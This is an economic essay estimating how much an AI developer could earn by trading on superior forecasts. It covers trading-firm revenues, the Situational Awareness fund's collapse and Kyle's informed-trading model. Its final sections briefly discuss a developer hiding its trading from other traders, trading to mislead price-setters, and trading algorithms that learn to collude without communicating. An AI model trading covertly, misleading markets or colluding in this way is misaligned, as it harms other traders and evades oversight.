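### The results of the largest trading firms

The table lists three proprietary trading firms and, for comparison, the bank JPMorgan Chase. Net trading revenue is a firm's trading gains minus its trading losses, before staff pay and other running costs. The 2025 figures come from a Reuters report, VCCircle's *Jane Street's $40 bn trading revenue tops rivals* (2026). The 2026 figures come from IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss*, Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*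 and *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*, and Quartz (2026).

| Firm | Trading revenue, 2025 | Trading revenue, one quarter of 2026 | Profit in that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | $16.1 billion (January–March) | $10.3 billion |
| Hudson River Trading | $12.3 billion | $11.4 billion (April–June) | $7.4 billion |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | $7.3 billion (April–June) | $3.3 billion |
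| JPMorgan Chase | $35.8 billion | $12.1 billion (April–June) | – |

The three trading firms together took in about $64 billion in 2025, roughly ten times Medallion's yearly profit. The firms are private, and most of their figures come from unnamed people who had seen the results.

The firms' profits were well below their revenue. Citadel Securities kept about $5.4 billion of its $12.2 billion in revenue as profit in 2025, or 44%, according to The Business Times' *Citadel Securities nets record US$12 billion trading haul*. It spent $3.5 billion on pay alone in the first eleven months. Jane Street and Hudson River kept about 65% of their revenue in the quarters shown. If the three firms kept between 44% and 65% of their revenue in 2025, their combined profit was $28 billion to $42 billion.

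Jane Street's $39.6 billion includes gains on long-term investments, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Lost $15 Billion in Its First Down Month*. The firm was an early investor in the AI developer Anthropic and in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Press reports consistently describe the contribution from these stakes as large but don't give an amount, so $39.6 billion is an upper limit on what Jane Street earned by trading. Citadel Securities' figure is a closer measure of trading income because Ken Griffin's hedge fund, Citadel, is a separate business.

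Jane Street's quarterly filing shows 23.8 million Nvidia shares worth $5.44 billion at the end of September, but leaves out short positions (Chittum, 2026, *Jane Street more than doubled its Nvidia stake last quarter, filings reveal*). The filing therefore doesn't show whether the shares were a bet on Nvidia or offset options and short sales that Jane Street made while serving customers.

### Jane Street's July loss

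Jane Street reportedly lost about $15 billion in July 2026, its first losing month in about a decade. Part of the loss came from its investment in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bet heavily on AI companies, and part from Asian shares unrelated to AI. Chittum notes that Jane Street has not confirmed the reports.

Even so, the firm had made more than $40 billion since January. IBTimes UK says this total runs to the end of July and includes the loss. If so, Jane Street had made more than $55 billion by the end of June. About $39 billion of that would have come in the second quarter, as much as in the whole of 2025.

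Jane Street's second quarter is a poor guide to what superior forecasting can earn, because some of its gains were soon reversed. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *“AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿*, quotes an internal memo in which the firm said its July loss came largely from the same trades that had done so well in the second quarter. From April to July it made about $24 billion, or $6 billion a month, close to the $5.4 billion a month it made in the first quarter.

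Market conditions also matter a great deal. Hudson River's revenue in the second quarter was more than four times that of a year earlier, and Citadel Securities' more than tripled. The news reports attribute these increases to the war in Iran and wild swings in technology shares, which gave traders larger price movements to profit from. The firms' forecasts are very unlikely to have improved that much in a year, and trading volume rose only slightly. Miami International Holdings (2026), which runs several exchanges, reports that an average of 19.0 billion US shares changed hands each day in the first eleven months of 2026, only 7% more than in the same period of 2025. Revenue would presumably be much lower in a calmer year, and even 2025 was a record.

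### How much of this comes from forecasting

The trading firms earn much of their revenue from market making, which requires fast connections, access to every exchange and enough capital to hold what the firm buys. Citadel Securities had $21.8 billion of trading capital at the end of 2025. Good short-term forecasts help a market maker avoid buying just before a price falls, so an AI lead would be useful, but a developer would also need the connections, exchange access and capital.

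The banks' revenue is even less relevant, because a growing part of it comes from lending to hedge funds, and nobody can win that money with a better forecast. The five largest investment banks earned $67 billion from equities in the first nine months of 2026, $7 billion more than in all of 2025, according to UA.News' *Three Wall Street banks earn $52bn from equity trading*, which relays a CNBC report. Goldman Sachs alone earned a record $3.37 billion in the third quarter from financing clients' share trading.

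Jane Street also runs what Reuters describes as a hedge-fund-like operation, which holds positions for weeks or months. According to Finance News Network's *Jane Street Records Staggering Q1 Trading Haul*, medium-frequency strategies, which hold positions for minutes to days and rely on machine analysis, contributed much to the firm's first-quarter results. This kind of trading is closer to what an AI developer would do, but again nobody has published how much it earns.

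Quadrature Capital is a better comparison. This London firm trades only its founders' money, holds positions for hours to days and uses machine learning to find opportunities. In 2025 it made $8.7 billion in trading profits with 246 employees, according to Hedgeweek's *London quant fund Quadrature generates $8.7bn in trading profits*, which relays a Financial Times report. It paid more than £1.14 billion in UK corporation tax. At the main UK rate of 25%, that implies a taxable profit of about £4.6 billion (roughly $6 billion), so a substantial part of the trading profit probably went on pay and other costs.

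Like Renaissance, Quadrature returned its outside investors' money. It did so in 2018 because it had concluded that further growth could hurt its returns. It now plans to expand from shares into futures, options and currencies, as one would expect if it had reached the limit in its original market. Quadrature and Medallion both seem to earn between $5 billion and $10 billion a year from forecasting. Either figure could reflect an unusually good period, but the two firms use different people and different systems, so the similarity is at least suggestive.

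These profits are closer to a lower bound than an upper bound on what an actor with an AI lead could earn, because very good traders earn them while competing with each other. A much better forecaster could take some of its rivals' profits and also find mispricings that they all miss.

### Academic estimates

Three academic estimates of the money available differ by a factor of about eighty, mainly because they measure different things.

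The smallest concerns speed. When news changes a share's value, market makers' old offers remain open for a moment, and fast traders race to take them before the market makers can cancel. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied these races using London Stock Exchange messages, which include failed attempts. They found about one race a minute in each large stock. The average race was worth only about half of the smallest possible price change, but they estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. An AI lead would be of little use here, because a typical race lasts less than ten millionths of a second and winning requires a faster connection.

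Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, measured the skill of ordinary fund managers in dollars by multiplying each fund's return above its benchmark, before fees, by the fund's size. This measure still captures the skill of a fund that has grown so large that its percentage return looks ordinary. The average fund took $3.2 million a year out of the markets, so three thousand such funds would take about $10 billion a year.

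*The Cost of Active Investing* (French, 2008) gives by far the largest estimate. It compares what investors in US shares paid in fees and trading costs with what they would have paid if everyone had held the whole market. The difference averaged 0.67% of the market's value a year from 1980 to 2006. On a market worth $60 trillion, that would be about $400 billion a year. If Grossman and Stiglitz are right that people spend on research until it only just pays, this spending is also a rough measure of the reward for research. But much of it goes to managers who find nothing, and investing has become cheaper since 2006, so $400 billion is probably far too high.

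### The capacity formula for a whole market

The formula gives an independent estimate. The AI that was right a little over 58% of the time earned $46,000 a day in a stock with $1 billion of daily trading. The same skill across $1 trillion of daily trading would earn $46 million a day, or about $12 billion over a year of 250 trading days.

Daily trading in US stocks is about that large. Miami International Holdings reports the volume in shares, 19.0 billion a day, which would be worth $950 billion at an assumed average price of $50.

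To earn the $12 billion, the fund would have to buy about $28 billion of shares every day and hold them for one day. Citadel Securities has somewhat less trading capital than that, so a large trading firm could probably do it by borrowing a little. An AI developer might find it harder, since it would still be paying for data centres at the same time.

The result depends heavily on the constant Y. The profit is $46 billion if Y is 0.5 and $3 billion if Y is 2. Volatility matters less. For a forecast of the same quality, profit is proportional to volatility, so $1 trillion of daily trading in a currency that moves 0.5% a day would yield only $3 billion. Currency markets therefore offer a forecaster less profit than one might expect from their enormous turnover.

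The quality of the forecast matters most. The next table measures it by the correlation between predicted and actual price movements over one day. The table assumes that volatility is 2%, Y = 1, price movements are normally distributed, and the fund trades more when it expects a larger movement. It leaves out the bid-ask spread, which would hurt the weaker forecasts most.

| Correlation with next-day movements | Average share of daily volume the fund trades | Yearly profit per $1 trillion of daily trading |
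|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | $0.15 billion |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | $1.2 billion |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | $9.5 billion |
| 0.3 | 4% | $32 billion |
| 0.5 | 11% | $148 billion |
| 1 | 44% | $1.2 trillion |

The $12 billion estimate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21. The published formulas that Alpha-R1 selected from had average correlations of 0.065 to 0.084, measured over five days instead of one. A fund can do better by combining many independent signals, as Quadrature and Medallion evidently do. But nobody knows whether a superhuman AI would reach 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5, and the profit at 0.5 is more than fifteen times the profit at 0.2. Mollick's second premise, that better forecasts yield very large sums, is therefore hard to judge separately from the first. A modest improvement over today's best funds would bring in billions, and a large one could bring in more than the whole trading industry earns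 now.

Forecasting 25-day movements equally well might again multiply the profit by about five, if the square-root law held for such large positions.

### Perfect foresight as a ceiling

The size of a day's price movement averages about 0.8 times the daily volatility. A fund that knew the direction of every movement a day ahead, and always traded the same amount, would have an edge of 1.6%. The formula then gives about $380 billion a year per $1 trillion of daily trading. If the fund also knew the size of each movement and adjusted its trades accordingly, the figure would be the $1.2 trillion in the last row of the table.

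Neither figure is a realistic forecast. To make $380 billion, the fund would have to trade 28% of all volume every day, but researchers typically observe the square-root law only up to about 10% of daily volume. The fund would earn about $240 billion if it stopped at 10%, and about $35 billion if it stopped at 1%, which is near the top of the range that contains most of the Tokyo metaorders. So even a fund that knew tomorrow's prices perfectly would earn less from US shares than Jane Street reported for 2025 if it kept its orders within this well-tested range.

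Prices also move together. A fund that knows the market will rise tomorrow wants to buy nearly everything today. The square-root law describes buying a single stock and leaves out the effect of buying hundreds of similar ones at the same time. If several chip makers' shares rise, people who own shares in other chip makers will ask for more too. If this raised the fund's impact by half in every stock, its maximum profit would fall by 56%, because that profit is proportional to the inverse square of Y.

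The more serious problem is that other traders would have to lose the money. A profit of $380 billion a year is about 0.15% of everything traded, or 15 cents on each $100. The whole bid-ask spread in the earlier example was 4 cents. Other traders' costs would rise several times over, and they would trade less, ask for much wider spreads or put their money in index funds. If half of trading disappeared, the fund's best profit would also fall by half, even if nothing else changed.

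By the same calculation, the more modest AI's profit of $12 billion a year is less than half a cent on each $100, or about a ninth of the spread. Most people would never notice a cost that small, especially in a year when volatile markets had changed their trading costs by far more. Staying unnoticed might therefore give an actor with an AI lead a good reason to stop at $12 billion a year, in addition to the difficulty of earning more.

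### Whether trading would beat selling access

Mollick's third premise is that trading would earn more than selling the AI. OpenAI and Anthropic each sell tens of billions of dollars of AI services a year, so a trading desk would have to be extremely successful to earn more.

Comparing profits is fairer than comparing revenues, because serving customers takes a lot of computing power. If a developer sells $60 billion of access a year and spends half of it on the computers that serve its customers, it has $30 billion left for research, salaries and new data centres. To replace that $30 billion, a trading desk would have to earn about as much as Jane Street, Hudson River and Citadel Securities together earned in 2025, or about three and a half times Quadrature's trading profits. In the formula, the AI would have to be right a little over 61 times in 100, instead of 58, across the whole US stock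 market. Although the difference in accuracy is small, no known fund makes anything close to $30 billion a year from forecasting alone.

A developer that gave up all of its sales to trade would therefore be taking a very large risk. If it instead reserved its best model for trading and sold one as good as its best rival's, it would lose only the extra revenue from selling the better model. If that extra revenue is $20 billion a year and half of it would go on computing, trading has to earn more than $10 billion a year to come out ahead. The AI with a $12 billion profit would narrowly do so.

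This is the most plausible version of Mollick's claim, and it depends on how readily customers switch developers. If they mostly stay with a developer whose public model is as good as anyone else's, holding back a better one costs the developer little. If they switch quickly to whichever model is best, a clearly better public model could take most of the market, and the developer would give up far more than $20 billion by hiding it.

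Selling a model brings in money sooner than trading with it. A developer can offer a new model to its existing customers on the day it is ready, while a trading business first needs data, brokers, capital and records of its own trading costs. Renaissance's equities group took four years to get its system working. An AI could probably shorten this a lot, but if the lead lasts only a year and the desk needs six months to start, the developer collects at most half a year's profit. Working with an established trading firm would save time, and such firms would be interested. Hudson River's head of AI, Iain Dunning, has said that the firm's computing capacity will increase dramatically next year.

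Trading income is also less steady. A developer that builds data centres has to make large payments on fixed dates, and a loss like Jane Street's in July could leave it unable to pay. Jane Street survived because it had made more than three times that amount in the preceding six months, and it still cut back its risk. A developer could trade more cautiously, but it would then earn less.

Trading profits also would not cover what the industry now spends on construction. The largest American technology companies together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. A trading desk that earned $12 billion a year would need between ten months and eight years to pay for even the secret project in the forum post's main scenario.

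These sums all depend on the AI making a very large number of short-term forecasts. Jane Street made money on Anthropic and CoreWeave without such forecasts, by buying stakes before most investors had seen how much AI would raise the companies' value. An AI developer that knows what its next model can do may be in an even better position to make that kind of bet, and with borrowed money it could make a very large one.

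## Large borrowed bets on a correct forecast

In November 2024, the hedge fund Situational Awareness began buying shares in SK Hynix, a South Korean memory-chip maker, at around 180,000 won each, according to IBTimes Australia's *SK Hynix Called The Nvidia Of The Reinforcement Learning Era* (2026). Demand from AI data centres later raised the price to about 2.9 million won. An investor who foresaw that demand could have multiplied their money by about 16 with that single forecast. They could have ignored daily price movements, as long as nobody could force them to sell.

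### Why slow bets can be larger

Suppose an AI correctly predicts that the stock in the earlier example, which trades $1 billion a day, will double within a year. A fund buys 5% of each day's volume for 100 days and accumulates $5 billion of shares. With Y = 1, the square-root law gives a market impact of 2% × √5, or about 4.5%. The actual impact of so large a purchase could be several times higher, but even a 20% impact would leave most of a 100% gain. The fund would make roughly $4 billion, whereas trading the same stock daily earned $11.6 million a year.

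The patient investor pays for market impact once to earn 100%, rather than every day to earn 0.5% as the daily trader does. With an edge of 100%, the most profitable purchase under the capacity formula is about 1,100 days' volume, or $1.1 trillion, which is more than almost any company with this much trading is worth. The position is therefore limited by the fund's own money rather than by daily volume. Volume matters again if the fund has to sell quickly, because selling $5 billion of shares in one day would be five times the stock's normal daily volume.

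Aschenbrenner, the founder of Situational Awareness, gave a similar reason for choosing a hedge fund over a venture capital fund, which would have bought stakes in start-ups. One of his investors recalled him saying that he could profit fully from advanced AI only in the world's most liquid markets, according to Fortune's *The AI investing boom gets its posterboy* (2025).

### Borrowing and forced sales

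A small fund with a very good forecast will want to borrow. One way is a total return swap, a contract in which a bank pays the fund any gains on a share, and the fund pays the bank any losses plus a financing fee. The fund deposits only part of the share's value and never owns the share. The bank often buys the share to cover what it might owe, so the purchase still moves the price.

Suppose a share costs $80 and will reach $100 within a year. A fund with $100 million borrows $300 million and buys $400 million of shares, which is fourfold leverage. If the price first falls by 25%, to $60, the shares are worth $300 million, which is what the fund owes. The lender sells them, and the fund has nothing left when the price reaches $100. Without the loan, it would have ended the year with $125 million.

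Lenders usually act well before that point. After a 10% fall, the fund has $360 million of shares and $60 million of its own money, so its leverage has risen from four to six. If the lender makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral, the fund may have to sell. To return to fourfold leverage, it would have to sell $120 million of shares, a third of its holding, and those sales would push the price down further.

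*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains how something similar can happen without any loan. Most professional traders invest other people's money, and their clients judge them by recent returns. If the fund in the example had not borrowed, the fall to $60 would have cost it 25%, but the gain it could expect from waiting would have risen from 25% to 67%. Suppose clients see only the loss and withdraw half their money. The fund sells half its shares at $60 and returns $37.5 million, and the other half eventually grows to $62.5 million. The clients end up with the $100 million they started with, even though the forecast was right. Traders can therefore have the least money to invest when prices are most wrong.

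An AI developer trading its own money would have no clients to withdraw it, but it would face the same problem if it borrowed.

Banks also limit how much a fund can borrow. In early May 2026, they charged hedge funds one to two percentage points above a benchmark interest rate for swaps on SK Hynix and Samsung. By June they charged 3 to 11 points above it, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Curb Hedge Fund Bets on SK Hynix, Samsung After Wild Moves*. At the top of that range, a fund with fourfold leverage would pay about 44% of its own capital in interest each year. Morgan Stanley turned away new trades in the two stocks. Few investors wanted to bet against such fast-rising shares, so banks sometimes had to use their own balance sheets. A fund that expects a share to double may accept the higher interest, but it can't make the trade if banks refuse.

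### The rise and fall of Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher with no professional investing experience, founded the fund Situational Awareness in 2024. He had just published a 165-page essay of the same name, which predicted artificial general intelligence by around 2027 and enormous demand for chips, electricity and data centres. The fund bought shares in companies that would supply these and bet against software companies that AI might replace. It gained 193% after fees in 2025, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), and 439% in the first half of 2026.

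Reports disagree about how large the fund became. *Citadel buys most of hedge fund Situational Awareness’ stock holdings* (The Business Times, 2026) gives a figure of about $20 billion from Reuters' sources. *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026) calls it a $24 billion fund. *‘Very expensive scars’* (Financial Express) cites a Business Insider figure of about $45 billion.

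The best evidence is Aschenbrenner's November 2026 letter to investors. Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), a reprint from the website ZeroHedge, summarizes the letter mockingly but in detail. Aschenbrenner wrote that the fund's net assets were a little over $4 billion in January and grew almost tenfold in six months, with about 90% of the growth from profits. This fits the reported return of 439%. If investors added $3.4 billion early in the year, that return would bring net assets to about $40 billion, and profits would account for 91% of the growth. The lower estimates may be out of date, since by the same arithmetic the fund would have passed $20 billion before the end of May. The $45 billion figure reportedly includes borrowed money.

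If the letter is accurate, the fund made more than $30 billion in half a year, about five times Medallion's yearly profit. But most of that profit was on shares the fund still held, and much of it soon disappeared.

At the start of July, the fund held shares worth 1.6 times its capital and had short positions worth about as much as its capital. *The market's big AI doubts are exposing the riskiest players* (Morrow and Towfighi, 2026) reports that an index of chip stocks rose almost 90% in the second quarter, then fell more than 20% in July. The short positions should have offset some of the losses. But the fund's short position in the memory-chip maker Micron gained only about 30%, while its shares in two other memory-chip makers, SK Hynix and Kioxia, lost 55% to 65%. Some of the software and outsourcing companies the fund had bet against rose by as much as 50%, according to Mint's *From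 Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion*.

Press reports often put the fund's leverage at about four, well above the figures in the letter. They may refer to a later date or use a different measure. If the shares the fund owned had fallen by 20% while its short positions stayed flat, it would have lost 32% of its capital, close to its actual loss by 22 July. Without any sales, its long and short positions combined would have risen from 2.6 to 3.4 times its capital.

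The fund sold its most liquid assets first, which left it with a portfolio that was harder to sell. In the last week of July, rumours of its trouble spread, and both its shares and its short positions moved further against it. Aschenbrenner suspected that someone had leaked details of its trades. He compared this to a bank run, in which fear that a bank will fail leads people to withdraw the money it needs to survive.

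On 30 July, Ken Griffin's hedge fund Citadel bought about $16 billion of the portfolio. According to bitfinance's *A $45 Billion AI Fund Just Got Liquidated Like a Crypto Trader*, the discount was more than 10%, and many of the shares rose by 15% to 25% within hours. The discount alone would have cost the fund at least $1.6 billion. Most reports say the sale covered nearly all of the fund's public shares, but Aschenbrenner wrote that he sold roughly half of them and closed every short position.

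The fund Situational Awareness lost 67% in July, or about $27 billion if it began the month with $40 billion. It was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026), but someone who had invested at the end of June had lost about two thirds of their money.

The fund also kept its Anthropic stake, which Reuters' sources valued at about $5 billion. 张's *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the fund agreed to sell Anthropic shares for $3.5 billion the night before the Citadel sale but withdrew the next morning.

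The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* summarises the most common view of the episode. That view is probably right about the leverage, but it is not yet clear whether the thesis is correct. AI shares fell again in October, when the data-centre company SharonAI, one of the fund's largest reported holdings, lost 58%. Investors may have been too pessimistic in July, or prices may have been too high in June.

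### What other people could see

Large investment managers in the United States must report some of their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. Situational Awareness reported its June holdings on 14 August, two weeks after selling much of the portfolio.

The reports were also easy to misread. The one for March listed $13.68 billion of positions, but $8.46 billion was in put options, which gain value when a share price falls, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026). The reports value options by the shares they cover, so a small payment can look like a large holding. In June, Micron was one of the fund's two largest reported positions, at about $5.6 billion, but Aschenbrenner later described it as a short. The position was probably mostly put options. If so, anyone who bought Micron shares to copy it was betting against the fund.

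SK Hynix, the fund's largest holding for much of its history, does not appear in these reports because its shares traded in Korea. Few foreign hedge funds can trade there directly, so they normally use swaps. NDTV Profit's *Banks Slash Cost Of Leveraged Bets On SK Hynix's Korean Shares* lists anonymity among the reasons funds like swaps. The banks still know who their clients are, and Barclays had refused to take on Situational Awareness because its bets were too concentrated in AI, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Situational Unawareness* (2026).

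Traders could sometimes identify the fund quickly without any official report. In early September, an analyst at the bank Nomura noticed that a "mystery buyer" had spent about $315 million on options in the same group of AI stocks that had fallen in July. Within days the *Financial Times* named Situational Awareness as a large buyer of such options, according to Freedom Bunker's *Bad Form To Blow Up Repeatedly* (2026). The fund was easy to identify because its opinions were already famous. An unknown buyer with the same positions might have stayed anonymous longer.

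A fund's fame can also raise the price of what it already owns. SharonAI's shares rose by more than 50% after the November letter recommended them, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*. The higher price helps a fund that has finished buying but makes it more expensive to buy more.

Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) report in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* that the Securities and Exchange Commission sent subpoenas to banks about the fund's trading. They note that such an inquiry can end without any action. The fund replied that regulators could be expected to examine any fund with high returns or dramatic losses.

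### How Archegos hid its positions

Archegos Capital Management, which invested the trader Bill Hwang's fortune, concealed much more. In the United States, an investor who owns over 5% of a listed company usually has to disclose the stake. Hwang used swaps and similar contracts with several banks, so Archegos may have owned few or none of the shares it was betting on. Market participants estimated his capital at $5 billion to $10 billion and his total positions at more than $50 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Billions in secret derivatives at heart of Archegos blow-up*.

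The positions became public only in March 2021, when some of the shares fell and Archegos could not meet its margin calls. Its banks sold more than $20 billion of holdings, and some shares lost up to 40% in a day. Each bank had known about its own contracts with Archegos but not the full extent of the others'. In 2024, a New York jury convicted Hwang of fraud, partly for misleading the banks about his portfolio.

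Swaps can therefore hide a very large position from the public while prices are rising. Legally hiding it from the lenders is much harder, because they ask about a client's other positions before they lend. An AI developer could truthfully tell its banks what it held without revealing the AI behind the bet. After Archegos, some banks also tightened their limits on this kind of lending, according to Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses*, which makes another position on that scale harder to build.

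### Trading on tomorrow's news

Even someone who knows future events may not know how prices will respond. Haghani and White (2024) tested this in *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich*. Haghani had been a partner at Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund nearly destroyed in 1998 by bets it made with borrowed money.

In one experiment, 118 young adults with financial training each received $50 and saw front pages of the *Wall Street Journal* a day early, with the market prices blacked out. They could bet on US shares and government bonds on 15 days, one from each year between 2008 and 2022. They were right about the direction of prices only 51.5% of the time. About half lost money, one in six lost everything, and the average player finished with $51.62. They predicted bonds better than shares but bet more on shares.

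Five experienced traders also played, and all of them made money, with an average gain of 130%. They were right about 63% of the time, skipped about a third of the opportunities, and bet more when they were confident. Five people are too few for a reliable comparison, but the results suggest that skill at interpreting news and sizing bets matters a great deal.

An AI developer that foresees its own next success would face the same difficulty. In late 2026, an Anthropic researcher announced that he had used Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and Anthropic's shares fell. A trader who knew of the announcement in advance might well have bought the shares and lost money.

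### What better sizing would prevent

A rule that the Bell Labs scientist John Kelly published in 1956 shows how large a repeated bet should be if the goal is for wealth to grow as fast as possible over time. For an investment with an expected yearly return μ above the cost of borrowing and a yearly volatility σ, an investor with leverage L has a long-run growth rate of

g = Lμ − L²σ²/2

The gain grows in proportion to L and the loss from volatility in proportion to L², so growth is fastest at L = μ/σ² and falls to zero at twice that leverage. The table uses invented but fairly generous values for a group of AI shares, with an expected return of 50% and a volatility of 60%. It assumes the investor keeps leverage constant by trading continuously.

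| Leverage | Result in a typical year |
|---|---|
| 1 | +38% |
| 1.4 | +42% |
| 2 | +32% |
| 2.8 | about 0% |
| 4 | −59% |

With fourfold leverage, the investor usually loses more than half their money in a year, even though the forecast is right on average. The average result is still a gain of more than 600%, because a few lucky years are so profitable. A gain of 439% in six months is poor evidence that a fund has chosen the right leverage, since badly oversized bets sometimes produce such gains too.

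Raising leverage from 1 to 1.4 adds only four percentage points to the typical return in this example, so a sensible AI would borrow little or nothing. If Situational Awareness had done the same, it would have kept control of when it sold. An investor who bought SK Hynix shares when the fund did, without borrowing, would still have had more than five times their money after the shares fell almost two thirds from their peak.

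Better sizing would not have prevented a large loss in July. Aschenbrenner wrote that it "should have been a 50%+ drawdown", so he blames the fund's construction for at most 17 of the 67 percentage points lost. Sizing alone would not have corrected his choice of hedges either. A better AI might have noticed that many other funds held the same shares and short positions, and would have to close both at once. But it would have needed data on those funds' positions, which their banks keep confidential.

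The rule also depends on estimates that an AI may not be able to make accurately. If the true expected return in the example were 25% instead of 50%, an investor who chose leverage of 1.4 would have roughly zero growth. A trader making thousands of short-term forecasts can check such estimates against the results, but there is only one AI boom to learn from. Even a superhuman AI could be badly wrong about when other investors will change their minds.

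An AI developer has a further reason to bet less on AI shares than an outside fund would. Its business already depends on the same forecast, and investors will probably be less willing to finance it when those shares fall. It could face margin calls on the AI shares it holds just as it became harder to raise money for its data centres.

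## What other traders can infer from orders and prices

Mollick's last premise is that the developer can keep its trading hidden. But its trading partners see orders and prices within seconds, long before anyone files an official report. They also have the strongest reason to look, because some of them are losing the money the developer makes.

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) introduced the standard model of what other traders can learn from orders and prices. Its informed trader is an insider, but the mathematics is the same if the knowledge comes from a better AI.

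### One informed trader among many uninformed ones

An informed trader knows what a share will be worth at the end of the day. Noise traders buy and sell random amounts. Market makers see only the total of everyone's orders. They compete until they make no profit on average, so the price they set is their best estimate of the share's value given that total.

Call the value v, with an average of p₀ and a standard deviation of σv. The noise traders' total order is u, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σu, and the informed trader's order is x. Suppose that each share of net buying raises the price by λ:

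p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

The informed trader then expects a profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x, which is largest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). At that size, the trader's own order uses up half of the mispricing. The market makers know that the trader behaves this way, so they can work out how much a given total should change their estimate of v. Only one value of λ is consistent with both sides' behavior:

λ = σv/(2σu)

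The informed trader's average profit is σvσu/2, and the orders remove half of the market makers' uncertainty about the value, measured by its variance.

The $100 share from the earlier examples has a daily volatility of $2. If σu is 1 million shares, which is a tenth of the day's volume, then λ is $1 per million shares. On a day when the share is really worth $103, the informed trader buys 1.5 million shares and expects to earn $2.25 million. The purchase raises the price to $101.50 on average. Averaged over all days, including those when the share is worth close to $100, the profit is $1 million. The noise traders lose that million and the market makers break even.

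The market makers learn something from the orders. If they see net buying of 1.5 million shares, they raise their estimate by $1.50. But the informed order and the noise order are typically the same size, so the market makers can't tell which one they are looking at.

Kyle's model also qualifies the earlier finding that profit grows with the cube of the edge. The market makers in his model know how good the trader's information is and adjust prices more sharply in response to orders when it is better. If the information becomes twice as valuable, λ doubles, so the profit only doubles. The capacity formula multiplied the profit by eight because it assumed that impact stays the same however good the forecasts are. Impact may stay the same at first, while nobody knows about the AI, but this becomes less likely as market makers learn what they are trading against.

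### Trading a little at a time

Kyle then let the informed trader spread the orders over the whole day. In this continuous version, the profit doubles to σvσu, or $2 million in the example, because the trader buys the first shares at lower prices instead of paying one price for all of them. The price moves steadily toward the true value and reaches it at the close. By then the market makers have inferred everything the trader knew, but the trader has already profited from it.

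During the day, the informed trader's orders are almost invisible among the noise traders' orders. If the share is worth $103, the informed trader buys about 3,800 shares in the first minute of a 390-minute trading day, while noise traders typically buy or sell about 51,000 shares net. In the first second, the informed trader buys 64 shares, while noise traders typically buy or sell about 6,500 net.

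The trader keeps buying, unlike noise traders, but the market makers can't detect this pattern because they have already used all the past orders to set the current price. If that price is their best estimate of the share's value, the next order looks as likely to be a sale as a purchase. In the continuous version of the model, the total order flow looks to them like a random walk with the same variance that noise trading alone would produce. *Insider Trading in Continuous Time* (Back, 1992) extended the model to more general distributions of the share's value and found that the informed trader never places a single large order in equilibrium.

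*Information and Learning in Markets* (Vives, 2009) reviews some models in this tradition in which an insider trades against their own information to mislead the people setting the price.

Kyle's result depends on several assumptions. Orders are anonymous, and noise traders keep trading however much they lose. Only one trader has the information. The market makers also know σv and σu, so they know that an informed trader exists and how much that trader is likely to know.

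A secret AI lead would break the last assumption. Suppose that in the version with a single round of trading, the market makers believe the trader's information is half as good as it really is, so they set λ at $0.50 per million shares instead of $1. The trader's average profit rises to $2 million a day. The noise traders lose only $500,000, so the other $1.5 million comes from the market makers. Their daily results would have a standard deviation of about $2.9 million, so after 15 days their average loss would be two standard errors from zero.

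Real market makers would take longer to notice their losses, since they deal with many traders and seldom hold shares until the true value is known. But as soon as they did, they could protect themselves just by raising λ, without knowing who was winning or why.

### Rivals with the same information

A trader who alone knows that an asset is underpriced can wait to buy it, but if a second trader knows too, each wants to buy before the other pushes the price up.

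In a single round of trading, this competition reduces total profit only moderately. In Kyle's model, N equally informed traders earn a total of σvσu√N/(N + 1). Two traders in the example would earn $943,000 between them, compared with $1 million for one. Ten would earn $575,000, or $57,500 each, and their orders would remove 91% of the uncertainty about the share's value, compared with 50% for one trader.

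Competition between traders with the same information reduces their profits much more over many rounds. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) found that these traders compete so aggressively that most of their information enters the price very quickly. As the time between rounds shrinks to zero, all of it enters immediately and the traders earn nothing. In the example, one trader who could trade continuously made $2 million, while two with the same information would make almost nothing.

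The profits from an AI advantage could therefore disappear very soon after a second laboratory catches up. They would last longer if the rivals knew different things. Two AIs that had analyzed different data would presumably find different mispricings, and each could still trade gradually on those the other had missed.

### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Equally informed traders could earn more if they all agreed to trade less. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that simple learning algorithms can end up trading less and earning more in this way without communicating.

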